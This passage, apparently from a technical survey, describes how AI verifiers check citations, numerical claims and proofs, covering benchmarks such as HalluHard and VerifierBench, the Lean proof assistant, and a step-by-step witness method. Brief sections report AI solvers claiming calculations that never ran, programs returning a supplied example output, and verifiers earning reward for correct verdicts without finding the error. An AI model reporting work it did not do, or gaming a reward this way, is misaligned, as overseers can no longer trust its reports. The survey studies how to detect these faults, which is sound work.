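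Judging whether a claim is supported is easier than choosing among finer labels. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with an annotator on 101 claims, 46 of them unsupported, and found that the judges agreed with the annotator 90–95% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one. *GANDR*'s judge caught 87.5% of the claims that annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were right, but when it had to choose among four labels, it matched the annotators only 45.8% of the time.

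Other judges tend to be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Many of the disputed claims were hard to interpret, and agreement rose to 75% when the researchers excluded a system that produced many of them.

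A verifier can also be more reliable when it labels a claim "supported" than when it labels one "unsupported." For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators rechecked labels from VeriScore, a method that compares claims with web evidence. They confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Rejecting every claim that VeriScore labeled "unsupported" would therefore discard many that the evidence did support.

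### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the solver must cite sources for its factual claims. The verifier judges each coding response as a whole. In the other three subjects, it works as follows.

1. A model extracts claims, each with its reference and the content attributed to that reference.
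2. A planner searches the web for up to five rounds and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. A program downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. A judge gives one verdict on the reference and another on the content. The claim counts as a hallucination if either fails.

One solver wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the verifier judged that the source did not support the claim.

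To test the verifier, two annotators spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten responses. SAFE, an earlier method, checks claims against short extracts from Google results instead of full documents.

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's verifier with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
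| OpenAI model with web search, with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three verifiers were worse at judging content than references. Their ranking on content is tentative because a difference of three percentage points is about four claims.

The solvers had the same difficulty. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still had content that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search reduced bad references from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that unsupported content remained common partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the solvers could not open from the links they found.

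### Audits of long research reports

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports to answer 130 research questions. A program tested whether each link worked, and a judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The share of citations that passed the support check was lower, ranging from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

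The models' citations supported their claims less often when the models were allowed to search more. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

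The absolute scores are probably too low, because judges of this kind reject many good citations. In a follow-up, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources from one long report, after altering about 60% of the claims. For example, one altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite one. The judges rejected about 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change. But they also rejected 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the claims the sources did support.

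At those rates, a report with perfect citations would score only 53–82%, a range that includes many of the scores in the audit. This estimate is rough because only about 115 of the 624 pairs were supported and the audit used different reports. Strict judging also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4's score fell so far as it searched more, unless the judge became stricter as well.

### Medical citations

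Jeong checked 4,863 citations that three models produced while answering open biomedical questions. Only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, did not exist. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, 37.4% of the real citations supported their claims, 46.7% partly supported them and 15.9% did not. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the unsupported share at 10.6%. The definition of "unsupported" affects the result more than the choice of judge, because counting partial support as a failure would raise GLM-5.1's figure from 15.9% to 62.6%.

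Medical experts still need to check these rates. Jeong measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two judges reached 0.755 with each other on a sample, but only 0.29 and 0.51 with non-expert human checkers, who flagged fewer citations. Two models can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a specialist would be.

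In a September 2026 study, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 reviews of cardiology topics, with 8,050 references in total. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references were problematic, compared with 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the errors, 0.6% were pure fabrications and 77% were "misattributions", in which a valid PubMed number belongs to a different article from the one cited.

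A mismatched number is a bibliographic fault that a verifier can find without reading the article, although Yesil Science presents these cases as real papers cited for claims they never made. The study's own verifier caught 60 of 62 problematic references in a test set of 270, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. That is a good result for matching references to records, but it is little evidence of how well the verifier would judge whether a source supports a claim. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found 49.34% of the model's orthopaedic citations fully correct in their bibliographic details, and describes this figure as an upper bound because nobody checked whether the papers supported the recommendations.

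### Existence and support in one pipeline

CiteVerify, a tool from the research organisation FirstPrinciples, checks whether a cited source exists before checking whether it supports the claim. It drops references that it cannot verify, then compares each remaining claim with the cited paper's abstract and retrieves the full text if the abstract is not enough. Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, used it on 46 reports to compare two versions of a system that writes physics reports.

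| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations checked for existence | 725 | 907 |
| Real works with wrong details | 10 | 2 |
| Invented works | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs of claim and citation judged | 3,293 | 4,611 |
| Pairs in which the source contradicts the claim | 65 | 86 |

A language model wrote the list of references in version A, and a program kept it in version B. The change removed the invented works but barely reduced the share of pairs that were contradictions, from 2.0% to 1.9%. The number of contradictions rose, which Sadeghi and Khajavi attribute partly to stricter evaluation, but the larger number of pairs is enough to explain it. They also found that the share of supported pairs rose in most reports, though they don't report how often people agreed with the verdicts.

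Many of the remaining faults were subtle. Some papers supported a narrower claim than the report made, and some were background reading that the report used as evidence for a prediction. Others contained a numerical limit that the report described as missing from the literature.

### Why verifiers miss unsupported claims

A verifier may not see the relevant part of the source. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can accept a false claim because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it, or reject a true one because the evidence is in a table or footnote. CiteVerify reads the full text only when the abstract doesn't settle the question, so it may accept a claim from an abstract that overstates a result without reading the limitations section. Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts. A full-text check of 149 citations found 16.1% unsupported, close to the main estimate, so the overall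 rate may be accurate even if some individual verdicts are wrong.

Evidence can also be spread over several passages. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a small verifier and sorted its mistakes. The verifier sometimes mistook shared words for support, mishandled negation, or failed to combine information from several sentences. Failing to combine information often leads to false alarms. If two sources each establish half of a claim, a verifier that judges them separately finds only partial support in each. *CompareDR* therefore lets sources support a claim jointly, but forbids the judge to supply a missing premise.

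A verifier is more likely to miss an error when one passage supports the claim and another undermines it. Suppose the blood pressure trial also reported, several pages later, that the placebo lowered pressure by 8 mmHg. A verifier that retrieved only the earlier sentence would accept that the drug works. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls such a case an "undercutter" and treats it as a separate problem that its method does not solve. The method does address lost context, because after splitting a claim it compares the retrieved passages with the full claim.

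Finally, a judge may rely on facts it learned in training instead of the source. In Jeong's vaccine example, a judge that had learned the trial's results might accept the 91% figure even though the cited paper is about eyes. One test for this keeps the claim fixed and changes the source. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, used 5,227 pairs of Wikipedia sentences that differ only in a number, where one version supports the claim and the other refutes it. A judge that ignored the source would give the same answer twice and never get both right. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got both right for 84.3% of the pairs, so it usually followed the source. A larger model has learned more facts and might ignore the source more often.

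### Altered numbers

Aarnes and Setty also tested the reverse case, keeping the evidence fixed and changing the claim. They took true claims from a collection of real fact-checks, altered a number in each so that the claim no longer held, and asked models whether the altered claim was true. The table shows the detection rate for each type of change. The last column is for a copy of Qwen3-8B that they trained on altered claims.

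| Change | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number in words | 12 → fifteen | 86.1% | 86.1% | 69.6% | 96.3% |
| Wrong approximation | 1,025 → about 1,200 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Wrong range | 25% → 30 to 40% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| Random number | 100,000 → 423,823 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| Minus sign added | 4% → −4% | 39.2% | 53.9% | 27.3% | 98.1% |
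| Number hidden | 100,000 → ####### | 17.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 100.0% |

The claims with hidden numbers make the models look worse than they are, because a claim with its number blanked out is incomplete, and the test labels it false only by convention. Without those items, GPT-5.4 Pro's average would rise from 74% to about 87%. The models' failure to handle minus signs is more serious. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), an earlier study of the same changes, found that many models dismissed the sign as a typing error.

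Models also reject true claims when only the form of the number changes. In *NumPert*, GPT-4o rejected 20% of true claims in their original wording and 45% when a correct range replaced the exact number, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25%. GPT-5's rate rose only from 24% to 27%. Newer models may be less affected by rewording, but GPT-5.4 Pro still rejected 22% of the true claims in their original form.

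Training fixed the errors it targeted but introduced a new kind. The trained Qwen3-8B got both answers right for 54.5% of the Wikipedia pairs, down from 84.3% before training. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers are close rather than whether the claim's inequality holds. Training on both kinds of example raised its score on the pairs to 97.2% and kept its accuracy on altered claims at about 98%.

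Altered evidence can cause a verifier to misjudge whether a source supports a claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) compared several ways of corrupting evidence and found that misleading edits and the removal of key passages reduced accuracy most, while irrelevant replacements reduced it least. A verifier can often ignore irrelevant text, but it can't tell from a passage alone that someone has changed it.

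An unsupported claim can also contain a number that appears in the source but refers to something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only searched the files for the number would accept 87–95% of these misattributed values.

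The researchers' own program also compares the words around a number with the label on the result. It certified 85 claims, and annotators could trace 78 of them to the right source. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Annotators could also trace most of the claims the program declined to certify, so a failure to certify is a poor reason to reject a claim without checking it again.

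### Altered wording

Judges catch many changes in wording, even though these leave no number to compare. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), a test of AI agents that check scientific papers, researchers pointed citations at the wrong papers and widened claims beyond their evidence, such as by extending a result from one dataset to two. The agents found every planted fault in all three runs. They flagged none of the untouched citations and raised two flags on untouched claims, both about explanations that the paper argued for but had not measured.

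Leung and colleagues found that rejection rates varied more with how a claim was altered. Judges rejected nearly all negated claims, but only about 86% of those that mixed true and false elements, understated a result or credited it to the wrong person. This would be expected if judges rely partly on a claim's overall resemblance to the source, because a partly true claim keeps more of the original meaning than a negated one.

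Rewording a claim can also mislead a verifier, even when the correct verdict stays the same. Islam and colleagues used a language model to rewrite scientific claims repeatedly until a verifier's answer became inconsistent, for example by replacing "positively" with "not negatively" or by joining a refuted claim to a supported one. MultiVerS, a specialised verifier of scientific claims, remained highly vulnerable to these rewrites. Because the search stops once a rewrite succeeds, its success rate measures how often a verifier fails against someone trying to fool it. Ordinary paraphrases should cause fewer errors.

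## How does a verifier catch an unjustified computation or step?

A proof or calculation often cites nothing, so a verifier has no source to look up or compare with the claim and must test the work itself. Different faults need different tests. The table shows four faulty answers to the problem of finding the largest real number x for which x² = 5x.

| Fault | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
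| Wrong result | "x² − 5x = x(x + 5), so the solutions are 0 and −5, and the largest is 0." | Recalculation: x(x + 5) is x² + 5x |
| Right result from an invalid step | "Dividing by x gives x = 5." | Testing the step's conditions: nothing rules out x = 0 |
| Program output in place of an argument | "A program tried every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 and found 0 and 5, so the answer is 5." | Asking whether the cases tried cover all the cases claimed |
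| Calculation reported but never run | "I tested a million random values above 5 and none worked, so the answer is 5." | Comparing the report with a log of what ran |

Comparing the final number with an answer key exposes only the wrong result, because the other three answers are correct. Substituting the wrong result back into the equation would not expose it, since 0 satisfies x² = 5x, so the verifier has to redo the factoring.

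A machine-checked proof can rule out all four faults, because a program checks every step, including every calculation. But someone must first translate the problem and the argument into a formal language, so many verifiers work on ordinary mathematical prose instead.

### Recalculation and tolerance

A verifier can hand a calculation to a program, which redoes it and compares the two results. The comparison needs a tolerance for small differences because computers round decimals. In many programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. An absolute tolerance allows the same difference for every number, while a relative tolerance grows with the number. A relative tolerance of 0.1% allows a difference of 0.005 around 5 and a difference of 5 around 5,000.

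Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, built a verifier of this kind for tasks in which an AI agent writes a program to reproduce the output of existing scientific software. To test it, they shifted one number in each of 2,315 correct outputs by a multiple of the tolerance. The verifier accepted every shift of up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every shift of 1.01 times or more.

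The verifier applied its tolerance exactly, but the tolerance itself could still be wrong. After fixing the verifier's settings, the researchers audited it on 1,200 new outputs, 400 sound and 800 faulty. It accepted three faulty outputs. Two had a circuit simulation value that was off by one unit, which was within the relative tolerance, and the third was a slightly skewed 3D shape. The verifier also rejected six sound outputs, all shapes that matched the reference but used a different mesh.

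A tighter tolerance would catch more small errors but also flag more harmless rounding. Choosing the tolerance by the kind of quantity makes more sense, because a count of components should match exactly but a simulated voltage rarely will.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose a verifier allows an error of 0.1% per step and checks each step only against the previous result. If each of 100 steps comes out just under 0.1% too high, every step passes, but the final result is about 10% too high. Recalculating from the original inputs would catch this.

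### Testing a step's conditions

When the numbers are right, the verifier has to identify what each step requires and check whether the solver has established it. Dividing by x requires only that x is not zero, but many theorems have several conditions.

Kong and colleagues describe a solver's attempt to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all closed curves enclosing a given area. The solver showed that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle. The conclusion is true, but the experts marked a fatal error because the solver never showed that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number. Every whole number above 1 has a larger square, so none can be the largest, which leaves only 1. The argument fails because there is no largest whole number.

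Sometimes the solver relies on a result that is simply false. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, describe a solver that appealed to "a known inequality" about four positive numbers. When the numbers multiply to 1, it says that

a/b + b/c + c/d + d/a ≥ a + b + c + d.

The inequality has no name or author to search for, so a database search is unlikely to settle whether it is true, but trying some numbers can. If a = 81, b = 3, c = 1/3 and d = 1/81, the product is 1, the left side is about 63 and the right side is about 84, so the "known" inequality is false.

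A counterexample also makes the verifier's objection easy to check. In *Theorist Toolbox*, a draft on using language models for economic theory, Koren (2026) had one model propose results and another try to refute them. The second model overturned three claims, one with an explicit counterexample. It also flagged standard conventions as errors, so Koren recommends checking the algebra behind every objection before accepting it. This was a single worked example, so it cannot show how often a second model helps.

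### VerifierBench

Kong and colleagues' VerifierBench, released in July 2026, measures how well models judge whole proofs. It contains 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts with PhD-level training marked and explained the errors in each proof. The researchers favoured plausible proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts, so these proofs are probably harder to judge than a random sample.

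Each verifier received a problem and a proof, and had to give a verdict with reasons. The table shows six of the eleven configurations tested. "Xhigh" is the higher of two reasoning settings tested for GPT-5.5.

| Verifier | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
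| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 43.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but scored only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the reasons matched and agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

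The 55.1% score includes partial credit. A rejection earns full marks if it identifies all the relevant errors, three quarters if it finds the main error but misses smaller ones, and half if its reasons match those errors poorly. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. Given its score, its reasons could have been broadly correct for as few as 37% of the invalid proofs or for nearly all of the 73%.

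Kong and colleagues also sorted the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted by the error it had missed.

| Missed error | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Unjustified leap to a conclusion | 51 |
| Computational error | 15 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 |
| Misread problem | 11 |
| Citation error | 11 |
| False mathematical fact | 5 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 |
| Misapplied theorem | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

A "citation error" here is a reference to the wrong earlier step in an otherwise correct proof, not a reference to an invented paper. Under the grading instructions, a proof is correct only if the experts found no errors, even repairable ones, so accepting a proof with a wrong step number can count as missing an error.

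Calculating GPT-5.5-xhigh's detection rate for each type of error requires the total number of errors of that type in the collection, which the researchers do not give. These counts alone therefore don't show that the model is worst at noticing leaps. If there were 300 leaps and 20 computational errors, it would have caught 83% of the leaps and only 25% of the computational errors.

Leaps may dominate the list because solvers make so many of them. Kong and colleagues sorted the 177 failed proofs of a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and found 41 leaps and 11 computational errors. That ratio of 3.7 to 1 is close to the 3.4 to 1 among GPT-5.5-xhigh's misses. The two ratios come from different sets of proofs, but they are consistent with a verifier that catches both types of error at about the same rate.

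Skill at writing proofs only partly carries over to judging them. On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, the better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but also to accept fewer valid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error.

### Detection rates by type of error

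Yang and colleagues do give the number of errors of each type. They trained open models to judge proofs, using about 20,900 examples labelled valid or invalid, and tested them on 238 other human-labelled proofs. They sorted the 97 invalid ones into three groups. The table shows the share of each group that their 8-billion-parameter model, ProofVerifier-8B, rejected before and after training.

| Fault | Proofs | Before training | After training |
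|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented result | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

These figures do not show that one type is easier to detect than another. The smallest group has only 15 proofs, so one proof changes that group's figure by almost seven percentage points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest figures after training.

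The improvement from training is more convincing. Across all three groups, the detection rate rose from about 44% to 57%. The model's overall accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, which implies that it accepted about 90% of valid proofs both before and after training. It therefore caught more faults without rejecting noticeably more valid proofs. It still accepted almost half of the proofs that relied on invented results. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, was 82.4% accurate overall, but Yang and colleagues break down the errors only for the smallest version.

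A model can earn these scores without finding the actual error, and the reward in training depended mainly on the verdict. In one transcript, the model repeated itself, listed vague faults and still reached the right verdict. Yang and colleagues used another model to withhold the reward from such garbled reasoning. Kong and colleagues rewarded their verifier for the quality of its reasons. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, while a version rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3%.

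### Requiring repeated passes to agree

A model may detect a flaw on one reading and miss it on the next. Kong and colleagues therefore run their finished verifier eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs do. On the same 94 proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The trade-off looks favourable, but with so few proofs it means rejecting at most seven or eight more invalid proofs and one or two more valid ones.

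Both changes are much smaller than they would be if the passes were independent. If each pass independently had a 23% chance of missing an error, all eight would miss it less than once in 100,000 times (0.23⁸). With independent passes, the rule would also accept only 19% of valid proofs (0.814⁸).

The model evidently tends to make the same mistakes on the same proofs across the eight passes. Repetition helps only with errors that the model detects some of the time. A different model or a different kind of check is more promising for errors it never detects.

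### Requiring support for every step

Another approach makes the verifier write out what each step depends on. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an agent that expands each step into a more detailed argument and sorts what it uses into three sets:

- Γ, the premises and results already available in the proof;
- Σ, theorems and other substantial facts from outside the proof;
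- T, routine rules of logic and algebra.

A step with conclusion a is valid if a follows from Γ and Σ by the rules in T, written Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a. In the x² = 5x example, the division by x fails this test because x ≠ 0 is in neither Γ nor Σ.

Every step starts as "open". The agent marks it "verified" only if the detailed argument is complete and each outside result has a proof or a precise source and applies to the case at hand. To mark a step "flawed", the agent must name a specific false statement, contradiction or invalid inference, then recheck that the objection is more than a quibble. It accepts the proof if every step is verified and rejects it after confirming a flaw or going five rounds without progress. Saldivar and Slivinski's verifier also makes dependencies explicit, but rewrites the answer before checking it.

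Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge of research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. A verifier was scored correct on an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Invalid proofs judged correctly (of 10) | Valid proofs judged correctly (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
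| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 8 | 7.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 as the strict step-level agent | 10 | 8 |

The strict agent caught all 10 invalid proofs, including one that all three simpler methods accepted in every run. But overall it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as reading one sentence at a time, which missed one invalid proof and raised one fewer false alarm. Most of the gain may therefore come from reading in small pieces, though 21 proofs are too few to tell.

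All three of the agent's false alarms came from unstated conventions. In two cases, as in the x² = 5x example, the proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that, by its stated definition, could have zeros there. Experts assumed that the matrices used in practice do not. The third proof relied on an assumption the agent lacked. Researchers in the field assume that a certain kind of group is "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it. When Sun gave the agent the reference solution and the problem's conditions, it accepted the proof.

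The First Proof problems and expert comments are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure to this material. As a further check, Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro simply to find any flaws or substantial gaps, and it judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects Gemini had learned from the published answers, which would make its perfect score a poor guide to how well it would judge new proofs.

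### When a program's output replaces the argument

A program can do part of a proof if the solver explains why the program's output is enough. Suppose the problem asked only for whole numbers with x² = 5x. If x is greater than 5, then x² is greater than 5x. If x is negative, then x² is positive and 5x is negative. Only the numbers from 0 to 5 remain, so a program that tries those six completes the proof. Without these two observations, a search up to 1,000 would not rule out a larger solution.

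One of the faulty proofs that Yang and colleagues collected made this mistake with a single test. The solver needed two expressions to be different for all positive a, b and f:

A = 3b(a + 4b + f) and B = (a + 2b)(b + 2f) + (2b + f)(2a + b).

It tried a = 1, b = 2 and f = 3, got 72 and 68, and concluded that A and B always differ. Changing f to 3.5 makes both equal 75.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied how often models rely on computation in this way. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python code is helpful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code-execution tool. They call the fault "tool-induced myopia" and define it as relying on tool output instead of the reasoning needed to justify a solution. Using code for an exact calculation within a complete argument does not count as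 myopia.

| Average over seven models | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing from the solution | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Share of comparisons won on reasoning | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step-level correctness score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The last three rows cover only problems with correct final answers. The average differences in reasoning are small, and the pattern varies between models. GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the models tested, preferred Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the tool in 58.6% of comparisons. Grouping solutions by how much they used the tool gives stronger evidence, because the reasoning generally deteriorated as the number of calls increased.

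Access to the tool also made arithmetic mistakes less common, but unsupported assumptions, logical gaps and invalid strategies became more common in nearly all the models. A verifier that mainly redoes calculations would therefore catch fewer errors in these solutions, because more of the errors are in the reasoning.

The researchers found the fault in 54.3% of the suspicious solutions they read. This figure doesn't estimate how common the fault is overall, because they chose the ten solutions per model that skipped the most reference steps. They chose these from solutions that had a correct answer, lost the comparison on reasoning and contained errors according to a separate step-level model.

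Phrases such as "systematic checks show" sometimes reveal the substitution, but GPT-5 often made it without one. Checking each step separately may also miss it, since "the program found no other solution" can be true. The verifier has to compare the cases the program covered with the cases the conclusion covers.

### Calculations that never ran

A solver can also report a calculation that never took place. The text alone may not reveal this, because an invented result can look like a real one and may even be correct. The verifier needs an execution log, which records the programs that ran and their inputs and outputs. The log has to come from the system that runs the code, because the solver could also make up a log.

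The verifier looks in the log for a run that matches the description, then confirms that the run finished and that its output contains the reported number. It also has to read the code, because a solver that reports a million random tests may have run only a thousand, or tested a different equation.

Redoing a calculation can confirm the number, but not that the solver ran anything. This hardly matters for a simple sum. It matters much more when the solver's report is itself the evidence, as in "I tested a million values and found no counterexample", or when repeating the calculation would take too much time or computing power.

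A log can also show a real run that did not perform the calculation. Li and colleagues examined 2,781 workspaces in which Qwen3.8-Max had tried to write programs that reproduce scientific software. In 1,591 cases, the program gave the same output for different inputs, and 75 programs returned an example output supplied with the task. Many of these programs may be unfinished rather than meant to mislead, but running them again with different inputs exposes the problem either way.

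Wholly invented runs are harder to count. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' study does not cover them, because its code really ran. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' audit of AI-written papers is more relevant, but most of the unsupported numbers it found were real values taken from the wrong place. Some of the rest may have been invented, but an unsupported number does not prove that the agent invented a run.

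### What a machine-checked proof settles

In a machine-checked proof, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians do this in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. Freer and Subramanian explain in *Lecture 14* (2026) that only the kernel has to be trusted, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

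Lean would reject the division by x because the cancellation rule in its mathematical library requires a proof that x ≠ 0. It would also reject a step that uses an invented theorem, because it has no such theorem to apply. A program's search counts as proof only if the author also proves that the search covers every case.

The guarantee still depends on the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean mark a bogus proof as checked. An author can reduce this risk by exporting the proof and checking it with separate software. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, mentions this option in *Lean* (2026).

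The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original question. Lean would accept a proof that 5 satisfies x² = 5x, but that is a weaker statement than "5 is the largest solution". A wrong definition can cause the same problem and is harder to notice, because the theorem may read correctly while one of its terms means something else.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows why both the proof and the statement need checking. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers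 had to check the arguments in the rest themselves.

Lean rejects a sign error within a proof if the next step no longer follows, but it does not check whether the statement being proved matches the original problem. If someone translates x² = 5x as x² = −5x, Lean will accept a valid proof that the largest solution is 0, even though the largest solution of the original equation is 5.

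## Can rewriting an answer step by step expose hidden errors?

Theoria, the verifier that Saldivar and Slivinski built, keeps the argument in ordinary language instead of translating it into code for a proof assistant. A language model rewrites the solver's answer as a "witness", which lists what is known at the start and then makes a series of small changes to that list. Other models check each change separately. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that an unstated assumption will appear in the witness as an unjustified change.

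### States, changes and the rule for accepting them

A witness is a sequence of states S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each an ordered list of short statements. The top entry holds the answer, which starts as "ANSWER = ?" and is filled in at the end. The other entries hold what the argument has established so far.

Every change from one state to the next comes with evidence and one of three labels.

| Label | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
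|---|---|---|
| Citation | Applying a real theorem, definition, law or rule of inference | Conditions of the theorem that nobody has established, or a conclusion stronger than the theorem's |
| Computation | Arithmetic, algebra or trying every case | Assumptions made along the way, such as that x is a real number |
| Problem given | Facts that the problem states directly | Anything a reader has to infer from the problem |

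The last label is the strictest. If a problem statement includes "p is an odd prime", the rewriter can add that as given, but "p is at least 3" needs its own step.

The rule for accepting a change is

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L_τ(eᵢ; Sᵢ₋₁, P).

Δ is the set of substantive differences between the two states, and L is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ, with label τ, allows given the previous state and the problem P. The symbol ⊆ means that every change in Δ must also be in L, so the evidence must account for all of them. Any premise the evidence relies on must already be in the previous state. A step that adds a true statement still fails if its evidence does not justify adding it.

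S₀ has no previous state, so a separate judge compares it with the problem. Its answer entry must be open, and every other entry must restate the problem without any reasoning. Otherwise a rewriter could add a convenient assumption at the start.

### The missing condition in x² = 5x

The faulty argument about the largest real solution of x² = 5x could be written as the following witness, which is a hand-made illustration and not Theoria's output.

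| State | Change | Label and evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | ANSWER = ?; x is real; x² = 5x; no larger real number satisfies the equation | Starting state | Accepted |
| S₁ | Adds x ≠ 0 | Problem given | Rejected, because the problem does not say this |
| S₂ | Replaces x² = 5x with x = 5 | Computation: divide both sides by x | Accepted, because S₁ contains x ≠ 0 |
| S₃ | Adds "the equation has exactly one real solution" | Citation: Varga–Lindqvist theorem | Rejected, because no such theorem exists |
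| S₄ | Replaces ANSWER = ? with ANSWER = 5 | Computation: x = 5 | Accepted |

The missing condition x ≠ 0 has its own line in the witness, so the judge only has to look for it in the problem. A different label would not help, because the solver gave no calculation or theorem that rules out zero.

### From the solver's answer to a certificate

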